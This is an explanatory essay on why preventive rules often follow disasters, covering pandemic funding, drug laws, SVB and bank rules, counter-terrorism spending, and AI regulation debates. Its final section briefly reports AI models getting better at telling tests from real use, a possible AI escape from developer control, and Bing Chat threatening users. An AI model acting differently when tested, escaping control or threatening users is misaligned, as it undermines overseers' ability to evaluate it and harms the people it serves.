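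These results make the capability trap believable, but they don't isolate its cause. Plants that adopted the programme may have had better managers, and some of the fall in Lima's pump failures may have come before 1994. The article also has no promotion records showing that people who prevent problems do worse than people who fix them. Pumps break often, so a company soon sees whether maintenance is working. A company guarding against a once-in-a-century explosion could stay in the trap much longer without noticing.

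Success can also weaken prevention. A member of Du Pont's team predicted that as soon as problems declined, the company would move people to other work and the problems would return. Company-wide job cuts later limited the programme.

### How money for pandemics rises and falls

The unnecessary swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 made the next US flu programme harder to fund. Congress had quickly approved $135 million for the 1976 programme. Two years later the Carter administration asked for $15 million to begin a permanent programme for people at high risk from flu. Neustadt and Fineberg report that the request stalled in Congress, where some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a proposal from the people responsible for the swine flu programme.

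The CDC's grants to help states prepare for health emergencies show the pattern more clearly. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress provided about $940 million for 2002. By 2019, just before COVID-19, annual funding had fallen to $675 million. Similar federal grants to hospitals fell from about $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million.

Congress added large sums when new diseases caused alarm. It approved about $6 billion in 2005 and 2006 as bird flu spread in Asia, more than $7 billion for swine flu in 2009, and $5.4 billion for Ebola in late 2014. The bird flu money is a partial exception to the pattern, since it came before any pandemic. Some decline after an emergency is reasonable, because a government doesn't need to buy the same stockpile every year. But the state grants pay for staff, laboratories and training, which need funding every year.

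COVID-19 led to far more emergency spending but little lasting growth in these grants. They reached $735 million in 2023 and stayed there in 2024. After adjusting for inflation, that was less than half their 2002 value. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion pandemic preparedness plan over seven to ten years, but Congress never funded most of it.

In March 2025 the Trump administration moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era health grants, but courts protected some of them. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Its 2026 budget proposal would have ended the grants to states and hospitals, but Congress kept them. The administration distrusted mRNA vaccines and argued that states should take responsibility for preparedness, and many voters remembered COVID-19 mainly for restrictions they had resented. Fading memories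 of the pandemic therefore can't fully explain these decisions.

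## Why do preventive rules so often follow a disaster?

Preventive laws, like pandemic money, often come after a disaster. In November 2001, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress required stronger cockpit doors on airliners, a rule much like the one Taleb's imaginary legislator had passed in advance. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars of regulation now widely accept that new laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Tight budgets can't be the main reason, because rules like the cockpit door requirement cost the government very little. A better explanation starts with who pays for a rule and who gains from it.

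### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. He first explored the idea in his book *Political Organizations* and developed it in the last chapter of a 1980 volume on regulatory agencies, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. The table gives his names for the four resulting kinds of politics, taken from The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012), along with examples, some of them from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

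| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A few people pay | Interest-group politics: telephone and cable companies fight over each other's markets | Entrepreneurial politics: Congress closes a tax loophole |
| Many people pay | Client politics: taxpayers fund the dredging of a harbour | Majoritarian politics: workers pay for public pensions |

Most rules against rare disasters are like closing a tax loophole, in that a few companies pay and the whole public benefits. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share a benefit this widely rarely organise. Take the earlier example of a measure that halves the risk of a $100 billion disaster and so saves $500 million a year on average. Suppose it costs ten companies $20 million a year each. The benefit is two and a half times the cost, but spread over 250 million adults it comes to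 $2 each. That isn't worth the time it takes to write to a legislator, especially since people who don't write are protected anyway. Each company, however, could sensibly spend $1 million a year on lobbyists if doing so cut the chance of the rule passing by more than five percentage points.

The companies also know that a rule would affect them. People who live below a dam can at least find one another, but the people who will take next year's untested medicine can't organize, because nobody knows yet who they are.

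According to R. Shep Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, this implies that lawmakers will hear too little from the many citizens who each want slightly cleaner air, while the costs of controlling pollution fall heavily on a fairly small number of companies. Taken literally, the theory predicts far fewer rules than exist. In the 1970s Congress passed strict laws on air, water and toxic chemicals over the objections of well-organised industries. Wilson's answer was that a skilled advocate can sometimes act for the unorganised majority, which is why he called this kind of politics entrepreneurial. The usual example is Ralph Nader, whose attack on unsafe cars helped bring about the federal car safety law of 1966.

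### What a disaster changes

An advocate's work is much easier after a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that draws attention to a problem. By the political scientist Thomas Birkland's definition, the public and policymakers learn of the event almost simultaneously, so officials have little chance to deal with it quietly. A disaster also creates a group of people with a large stake. If the $100 billion loss falls on 100,000 households, each loses a million dollars, and reporters can easily find them. Olson's theory doesn't fully explain why these people campaign for prevention, since a new rule can't undo their loss. Many do so out of grief or anger, and legislators find them hard to refuse.

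John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why this attention sometimes produces a law and sometimes only speeches. Kingdon describes three "streams" that usually run separately: the problems people have noticed, the proposals specialists are developing, and political conditions such as who holds office. When a problem suddenly becomes urgent, a "policy window" opens, and advocates try to present their proposals as solutions. The window closes once attention moves elsewhere, which is usually soon. That leaves little time to design a policy from scratch, so the proposals that pass after a disaster were often developed before it.

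Congress had argued for about fourteen years over who should pay for oil spills before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled some 11 million gallons of crude off Alaska in March 1989. In August 1990, Congress passed a law that settled the question and required new tankers to have double hulls.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares oil spills with earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents. Only some of these events changed the political agenda and eventually the law. Much depended on whether an organised group was ready to use the event. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers pressed for research and better building codes. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, so Congress mostly talked about relief.

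The change that follows a disaster may also be the wrong one. Birkland (2009) observes that disasters create political pressure to "do something", and asks whether policymakers learn the correct lessons. The United States reorganised much of its emergency management after the September 11 attacks, and four years later it could not cope with Hurricane Katrina.

### Two drug laws

Before 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and had checked the flavour but not the toxicity. The product killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could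 legally seize it only because Massengill had labelled it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol, rather than a "solution".

By then, Congress had been considering a stronger law for four years. According to the FDA's *Part II*, the agency asked for power to inspect factories, stop false claims about medicines and regulate cosmetics after Franklin Roosevelt's election. Carpenter and Sin list congressional hearings in 1933, 1934 and 1935. The Senate passed versions of the bill, but the legislation stalled in what *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes as a long battle between interest groups, partly over which agency should police advertising.

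Then parents of the dead children began writing to Washington. Maise Nidiffer, whose six-year-old daughter had died, asked Roosevelt to stop companies from selling such drugs. In June 1938 he signed a law that required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

An FDA history, *How did the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act come about?*, calls the deaths "the tipping point". That seems right for the safety requirement, which Congress added only after the deaths, but it is less clear for the rest of the law. A separate act settled the advertising dispute in March 1938, so a weaker version of the bill might have passed even without the deaths.

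The 1938 law also created the 60-day rule that Frances Kelsey used to hold back thalidomide, so Congress's response to one disaster helped prevent another. Thalidomide then led Congress to pass a second stalled bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had started hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought companies were overcharging. His bill would have weakened their patents and made them prove that their drugs worked. By June 1962, his opponents in the Senate had removed much of it. After Kelsey's story became public, Congress unanimously passed a stronger version, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments (*History of Federal Regulation*).

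The new law had more to do with Kefauver's proposals than with the disaster. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective and wait for the FDA's approval, but thalidomide had worked as a sedative, and the old law had been enough to keep it off the American market. The change most relevant to the disaster was tighter control of experimental drugs, since samples had caused some of the American injuries. Kefauver's patent provisions, which were unrelated to the birth defects, didn't become law. This is what we would expect from Kingdon's account, because the amendments came from proposals that were ready when the window opened.

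A disaster that happens mostly abroad can evidently open a window at home, at least when people can see how narrowly they escaped it.

### How bank rules weakened after 2008

After a rule becomes law, public attention fades, but the companies that must pay to comply with it still have lobbyists. American bank supervision after the 2008 financial crisis is one example. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses), the cash and easily sold assets a bank must hold, and tests of whether it could survive a recession.

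Banks just above the threshold paid for compliance every year. In 2015 Greg Becker, chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked the Senate Banking Committee to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his didn't endanger the financial system. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion with votes from both parties, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks starting at $100 billion. The Federal Reserve relaxed its own rules accordingly in 2019.

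Lawmakers may have had reasons besides forgetfulness to loosen the rules. Compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller banks, and their failures usually do less harm. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the 2010 act was named after, had also come to think the $50 billion threshold was too low, although by 2018 he sat on the board of Signature Bank, which later failed in the same week as SVB. But Wilson's scheme predicts that such rules will weaken whether or not the arguments for weakening them are good. The banks that stood to save money were organised, and few ordinary depositors had reason to follow a debate about asset thresholds.

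Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. The next day customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, and requests for another $100 billion were waiting on the morning of 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts the cost to the deposit insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

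### What the reviews blamed on the loosening

The Federal Reserve compared SVB's accounts with the rules that would have applied without the changes of 2018 and 2019.

| Earlier rule | How SVB would have done |
|---|---|
| Hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals | About $8 billion short in December 2022 and $14 billion short in February 2023 |
| Have enough stable funding for a year | Met the rule |
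| Subtract paper losses on bonds available for sale from capital | Capital ratio of 10.4% instead of 12.1%, still above the required 7% |
| Keep capital above 3% of total exposure | Met the rule |
| Take the Federal Reserve's stress test every year from 2020 | Its first test was not due until 2024 |

The $14 billion shortfall is about a tenth of the $142 billion that customers tried to withdraw in two days, so more liquid assets alone would not have stopped the run. The stress tests might not have helped much either. SVB's trouble came from rising interest rates, but the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the severe scenario for 2022 assumed rates on government bonds would fall.

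The old liquidity rule could still have helped earlier. SVB would have fallen short of it in every month from March 2022 and would have had to publish its liquidity figure each quarter, which might have led its managers to change course. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that they might instead have limited the bank's size and foreign business to avoid the rules. Its *Key Takeaways* concludes that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

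There is better evidence that the loosening weakened supervision. The Federal Reserve says the higher threshold delayed closer oversight of SVB by at least three years, and its staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Examiners spent 6,872 hours on SVB in 2020, when its assets passed $100 billion, and 24,719 hours in 2022, after a team for larger banks had taken over. However, the inspector general's review also attributes the weak supervision to a shortage of examiners, their inexperience with large banks, and a pause in inspections during the pandemic. The law firm Davis Polk, in its client note *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), interprets that review as faulting the new thresholds only for the years when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

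A newer review concludes that the loosening did not cause the supervisors' delays. The Federal Reserve commissioned it from an outside firm, Starling, under Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision. According to the initial findings, summarised in The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, supervisors knew or should have known of the main weaknesses by March 2022. The review attributes the delays to a long-standing culture of risk aversion in which staff hesitated to act unless they were certain of being right. Their hesitation resembles that of the official who waits because acting on an uncertain threat brings blame. The review doesn't settle whether a stricter liquidity rule would have helped.

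The origin of each review gives some reason to question it. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that staff wrote the first in under seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight. They wrote it at the request of Michael Barr, a vice chair who favoured stricter rules. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that some policy analysts question Starling's independence. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reports that Bowman is rolling back post-2008 rules and cutting supervisory staff. Even so, the reviews agree that SVB was badly exposed and that supervisors acted too slowly.

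SVB's failure has not led to lasting stricter rules. On 6 October 2026, Bowman said that the Federal Reserve would consider updating its asset thresholds to account for inflation and economic growth, and making broader changes to its rules for large banks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). One reason may be that the government guaranteed all of SVB's deposits, including the uninsured ones, so the bank's customers had little cause to campaign for prevention.

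### How typical these cases are

Drug laws and bank rules are famous partly because of the disasters that came before them. A rule that prevents a disaster has no such event to make it memorable, so histories of regulation overrepresent rules that followed disasters. The Food Additives Amendment of 1958, for example, required manufacturers to show that new additives were safe before using them. It followed years of congressional hearings, without any single mass poisoning comparable to the one the elixir caused, and nobody can identify the people it saved.

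Governments have also acted early on more dramatic dangers. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health restricted genetic engineering experiments in the laboratories it funded, before any such experiment was known to have harmed anyone. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in time to prevent most of the harm from ozone loss, although the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole had already alarmed the public.

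Coincidence can make laws look more reactive than they are. Suppose scandals about dangerous products happen at random, once every two years on average. Even if Congress chose the date of a new safety law at random, there would be a 63% chance of a scandal in the two years before it, so a historian who looked for a triggering event would usually find one. The elixir case is stronger evidence of a reaction, because Congress added a requirement aimed at exactly what had gone wrong.

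To find out how often lawmakers need a disaster before they pass a preventive rule, a researcher would have to list every rule of a certain kind, including the obscure ones, before looking into where each came from. Finding out how often disasters lead to rules would require starting from a list of disasters instead. That list would have to include disasters after which nothing changed, which historians of regulation have little reason to write about.

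## When is more prevention a mistake?

A disaster can also lead a government to spend too much on prevention. In the decade after the September 11 attacks, American spending on domestic counter-terrorism rose from about $25 billion a year to about $100 billion, in 2010 prices. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) ask how many attacks the extra $75 billion a year would have to prevent to be worth its cost.

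### Homeland security after 2001

Nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without the extra spending, so Mueller and Stewart calculate how many there would have to be to justify its cost. They assume that older security measures and a more alert public had already cut the risk by 45%, and that the new spending cut it by another 50 percentage points. An attack like the London bombings of 2005 does about $5 billion of damage, so that further cut saves $2.5 billion for each attack that would otherwise have happened. The new spending would pay for itself only if the country would otherwise face at least 30 such attacks a year. The table gives their break-even figures for attacks of different sizes.

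| Type of attack | Damage | Attacks a year needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| September 11 attacks | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 0.15 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

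In the twelve years after September 11, 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence inside the United States came to light, and the attacks killed 19 people in total. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the increase in security spending was probably too large, though they think some of it was worthwhile. By their estimate, stronger cockpit doors justify their cost. The FBI's $3 billion of counter-terrorism work might too, if the country would otherwise face one attack on the scale of September 11 every 60 years and the work cuts that risk by 90%. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's work but appear to add almost no protection. Bueno de Mesquita's model predicts roughly this pattern, since passengers can see a scanner but not an investigation.

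Officials had little reason to economise. A Cato Institute paper on risk analysis describes them as too afraid of how people would react if they relaxed useless measures, and of the consequences of "failing to overreact". Britain, Canada and Australia spend proportionately less than half as much on homeland security as the United States, according to Mueller and Stewart, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Putting Terrorism Risks in Context* (2014).

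The break-even argument is weakest for the largest attacks. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) puts the chance of nuclear terrorism at 4% a year, based on several authors' subjective estimates. At that rate, halving the risk of a $5 trillion bomb would save $100 billion a year, more than the whole $75 billion increase in spending. Halving the risk of a $1 trillion bomb would save only $20 billion. Mueller and Stewart think terrorists are very unlikely to manage either, but twelve years without an attack can't prove them right, because the chance of that would be 61% even with a 4% yearly risk. The extra spending may therefore have been worthwhile if nuclear terrorism is that likely and the money halved the risk, though this wouldn't justify body scanners, which can't stop a bomb in a shipping container.

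### Prevention and treatment compared

Medicine is a broader test of whether prevention is usually better value for money, because researchers have measured the costs and benefits of many preventive measures and treatments. They often count benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in perfect health is one QALY and a year with an illness is less. The cost-effectiveness ratio of a preventive measure or treatment is its extra cost divided by the extra QALYs it produces, so a low ratio means good value.

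Cohen, Neumann and Weinstein (2008), in *Does Preventive Care Save Money?*, compared 279 cost-effectiveness ratios for preventive measures with 1,221 for treatments, drawn from 599 studies published between 2000 and 2005. Both groups ranged from excellent to terrible value, with very similar distributions. They conclude that opportunities for efficient investment are "roughly equal for prevention and treatment", at least in the studies they reviewed (quoted in The Skeptical OB's *An ounce of prevention is worth … only an ounce of cure*). The health economist Louise Russell, quoted in NCPA's *An Obituary*, says that less than 20% of the preventive measures saved money, and that a similar share of the treatments did.

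Later work found much the same. *An Ounce of Prevention* (Newhouse, 2020) repeats the estimate that about 20% of preventive measures save money and adds that about 60% improve health for less than $100,000 per QALY, a common American threshold for good value. Another 10% cost between $100,000 and $1 million per QALY, and the last 10% either cost more or worsen health on average. Screening newborns for one rare metabolic disorder costs $160 per QALY, while screening all 65-year-olds with high blood pressure for diabetes costs $590,000. A narrower review, *Health Economics of Antibiotics*, found no statistically significant difference in value between preventive and curative antibiotics, but it had only six cost-effectiveness ratios for prevention.

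These findings are good evidence against favoring prevention in general, but they don't show that health budgets are well divided. The comparison counts each published ratio once, however many patients the measure could help, and researchers don't choose what to study at random. Niskanen Center's *The Role of Prevention in Health Care Reform* points out that preventive measures and treatments in the same price range may be for different diseases, so for any one disease, prevention could still be much better or much worse value than treatment. Health systems could also have left more good preventive measures than good treatments unfunded. Newhouse compares prevention to insurance, which can be worth buying even though it costs money on average. Nobody expects cancer treatment to pay for itself, yet American officials have sometimes held prevention to a stricter standard. *Medicare's Use of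 CEA for Prevention (But Not Treatment)* finds that Medicare considered cost-effectiveness when deciding to cover nine preventive services, but didn't consider it for treatments.

The public may instead be biased towards prevention. In the Dutch experiment reported in *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions*, people choosing between health programmes accepted 12,241 fewer healthy life years to get prevention instead of a cure. The article acknowledges that direct comparisons like this tend to favour prevention. Even so, some of the support for prevention in the American surveys may also come from people liking the idea, regardless of what it achieves.

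The rarer a disaster is, the more it costs to prevent each one. If a medical test costs $100, finding one case costs $10,000 when one person in 100 has the disease and $1 million when one in 10,000 does. A disaster that is a hundred times rarer must do a hundred times more harm to justify the same yearly spending on prevention. Many rare disasters are that harmful, but rarity alone is not a reason to spend more.

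### Several catastrophes at once

A measure can pass a cost-benefit test on its own and still not be worth buying after a society has paid for others. Martin and Pindyck illustrate this with two catastrophes that are certain to happen unless averted. Each would halve future consumption, meaning everything people use and enjoy. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later.

In the example, the same loss hurts more when people are already poor. Welfare in each period is minus one divided by consumption, where today's consumption equals 1. Total welfare is the sum over the two periods, and a total closer to zero is better.

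| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society does best by averting one catastrophe and accepting the other. Either project would be worthwhile on its own, because people would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to avert either catastrophe, and doing so costs only 35%. But once they have averted the first, they would give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to avert the second, which is less than the 35% it costs. They are poorer after the first project, so another sacrifice hurts more. They also gain less from further protection because their future is already safer.

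Averting the worst catastrophe and then moving down the list doesn't always work either. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society should avert one particular catastrophe if it can avert only one of three, but if it can avert more, it should avert the other two and accept that one. They also made rough estimates for seven real dangers, including a pandemic, a climate catastrophe and nuclear terrorism. Each was worth averting on its own, and averting all seven would cost about 16% of consumption. Yet under one assumption about how much losses hurt poorer people, society should avert five of the seven and accept the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. Under a stronger assumption, it should avert the climate catastrophe and accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call the numbers speculative, so these lists are only illustrations.

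The ordinary cost-benefit test still works for a few small projects, such as a single dam. It fails when the projects add up to a large share of the economy, even if each one is small. For example, if each of many projects costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, society should stop after about 17, by which point it has given up more than a fifth of its consumption. American spending on disaster prevention is far too small for this to be a reason to limit it.

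### Precautions that create other risks

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies usually become safer through resilience, which means learning from errors and recovering in better shape. He contrasted this with anticipation, which means trying to predict and prevent dangers. Predictions are often wrong, and a society that refuses to try anything risky can't learn how to make risky things safer.

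Suppose a city will suffer one disaster in the next decade. It could be any of ten equally likely kinds, each of which would do $1 billion of damage. For the same money, the city can either make itself immune to one kind or pay for emergency services that halve the damage from any of them. Immunity saves $100 million on average, and emergency services save $500 million. Immunity would be better only if the city could predict which kind of disaster will occur with more than 50% confidence. Emergency services count as preparedness, so this part of Wildavsky's argument is about which kind of prevention to buy. He goes further on new technology, where he recommends accepting some accidents.

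People can learn from an error only if some of them survive it. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. A decade earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle, which tell governments to avoid anything that might cause harm until it is shown to be safe, give no useful direction. Precautions carry risks too, so the principle would forbid both the danger and the protection against it. A regulator who holds back a new medicine protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without an effective treatment. Mueller and Stewart, in *Balancing the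 Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, report about 2,300 extra road deaths by the end of 2003 because people drove instead of flying, out of fear or dislike of the added screening. Screening for disease can also do harm. In a large study that Newhouse cites, mammograms flagged 116 of every 1,000 women, and 111 of those didn't have breast cancer. The follow-up can include a biopsy, which sometimes causes complications.

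Sunstein accepts a weaker precautionary principle, under which a lack of decisive evidence is not a reason to refuse to regulate. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) goes further for the worst risks and recommends precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. Sunstein argues that people sometimes fail to grasp how much an unlikely but catastrophic loss matters. Politicians may also delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits much later. And nobody can assign a probability to some dangers, so an ordinary cost-benefit calculation isn't possible for them.

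For irreversible harms that officials don't yet understand, Sunstein suggests paying for an "option" to prevent them later (*Irreversible and Catastrophic*, also from 2006). Stockpiling swine flu vaccine in 1976 would have been such an option, since the government could have waited for an outbreak before vaccinating anyone. But an option is worthless if there is no time to use it, which was the CDC's objection.

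Preparing for the worst case can be a mistake. One rule for doing so is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions artificial intelligence as a possible application, warns against this rule when eliminating the worst case would impose high costs and risks, give up very large benefits, or create new dangers of unknown probability. Sunstein's exception therefore makes precaution against catastrophes easier to justify, but someone still has to weigh the precaution against its costs and side effects.

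### What a fair claim to credit must show

If the absence of a disaster counts as success, a useless programme can get almost as much credit as a good one. Suppose a legislature funds equal numbers of good and useless programmes, each aimed at a separate disaster that, as before, has a 1% chance of happening each year without prevention. The good programmes halve that risk, and the useless ones do nothing. The legislature cancels a programme only if the disaster it targets happens. After 20 years, 90% of the good programmes would still have funding, but so would 82% of the useless ones, which would make up almost half of those left.

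Secrecy makes this worse. Dana Priest, a Washington Post reporter, often heard officials claim they had foiled terrorist plots they couldn't disclose. Mueller and Stewart report that when she asked for examples, even in general terms, she got none. The officials may have had good reasons for silence, but voters couldn't tell whether their claims were true.

A fair claim therefore needs evidence about the danger and the measure, not just a record without disasters. Under Mueller and Stewart's method, the yearly chance of the disaster, multiplied by the damage it would do and by the share of the risk the measure removes, must be greater than the measure's yearly cost. That cost must include any harm the measure causes. If money is limited, the measure must also do more good than anything else the money could buy, including relief.

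Suppose the measure from the earlier example, which saves an average of $500 million a year if it works, costs $200 million a year. It is worth buying only if it has more than a 40% chance of working. If engineers put that chance at 35%, a term without a disaster barely raises it, so the official who bought the measure still doesn't deserve credit. If tests had put the chance at 80% beforehand, the official would deserve credit for a sound decision even if the disaster happened anyway.

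The official's action must also have changed the outcome. If the airlines in Taleb's story had already planned to fit the same cockpit doors by 10 September, the legislator's law would have prevented nothing.

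## Have AI laws come before or after harm?

Legislators who want to prevent a disaster from advanced AI have little evidence about the danger or the precautions, because no such disaster has happened and the precautions are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second edition that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm. They make no policy recommendations.

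The first edition, from 2025, warned only that early measures might be ineffective or unnecessary. The second adds that a bad rule may be hard to remove. But it also finds that AI models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Legislators who wait may therefore not get better evidence.

The dilemma applies mainly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which might one day help someone build a biological weapon or escape their developers' control. But criminals already use AI for scams and fake sexual images, so laws against those uses respond to harm that has happened.

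### Whether to wait for proof

In 2024 the congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues opposed a California AI bill, partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of older computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on catastrophe from human-level AI, because there is no past data to check it against. These objections are serious because a rule's costs start at once, while its benefits depend on a danger that nobody can measure.

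In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote all three and reply that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine missions before it exploded on the tenth.

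Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries also used calls for more proof to delay regulation. They point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article on evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article didn't disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The researchers accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list fifteen process rules, such as risk assessments, incident reports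 and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine in full and the United States had one, a government institute that studies AI safety.

An example with invented numbers shows why this could work. Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and blocking it would cost society $2 billion in lost benefits. Blocking it would prevent only $1 billion of damage on average, so a ban isn't worthwhile. But suppose a $10 million test could show for certain whether the model is dangerous. Blocking the model only after a bad result would still prevent $1 billion of damage on average, and would give up an average of only $40 million in benefits. After paying for the test, society would be $950 million better off on average.

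A poor test could still be worth buying. If it caught only half of the dangerous models, the gain would be $470 million, or $274 million if it also wrongly flagged one safe model in ten. But if nobody can or will act on a bad result, the $10 million spent on the test is wasted. Process rules therefore work only if the company will hold back a dangerous model or a government can stop it. Casper and colleagues also call the risk of burdening the wrong companies "practically negligible", but they don't measure it.

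Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even without scientific certainty. They base this on the precautionary principle and the right to life. Part of their argument is that experts generally agree the risk isn't zero. A nonzero risk alone is not enough to justify such a duty, as Sunstein's criticism of strong precaution suggests.

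### Why California rejected one bill and passed another

The bill that Lofgren opposed, California's SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, submit them to the state attorney general and be able to shut their models down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and required yearly outside audits. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, plays down the burden, saying the safeguards mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

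Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the state shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller models might also prove dangerous. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), welcomed the veto because it thought the bill would have stifled innovation. The director of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that the veto gave up the country's most promising chance of responsible limits on AI (*Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support*, 2024).

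Newsom then asked three academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by their working group, argues that policymakers can use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, as well as observed harm. It gives the example of a nuclear weapon, which people can predict would do extensive harm without watching one explode. The report takes no position on any bill.

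The nuclear comparison is weaker than it sounds. Physicists can calculate an explosion from well-tested theory, as chemists could calculate the loss of ozone, but no such theory predicts what a future AI model will do. The report's account of the months after the veto provides better evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The next month, Anthropic released a model with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. These are the companies' own assessments, but companies have little commercial reason to call their products dangerous.

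Rishi Bommasani and colleagues recommend public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Bommasani was also first author on the article that Casper and colleagues had criticised. So by mid-2025, people on both sides of the argument about evidence supported rules that would produce more evidence.

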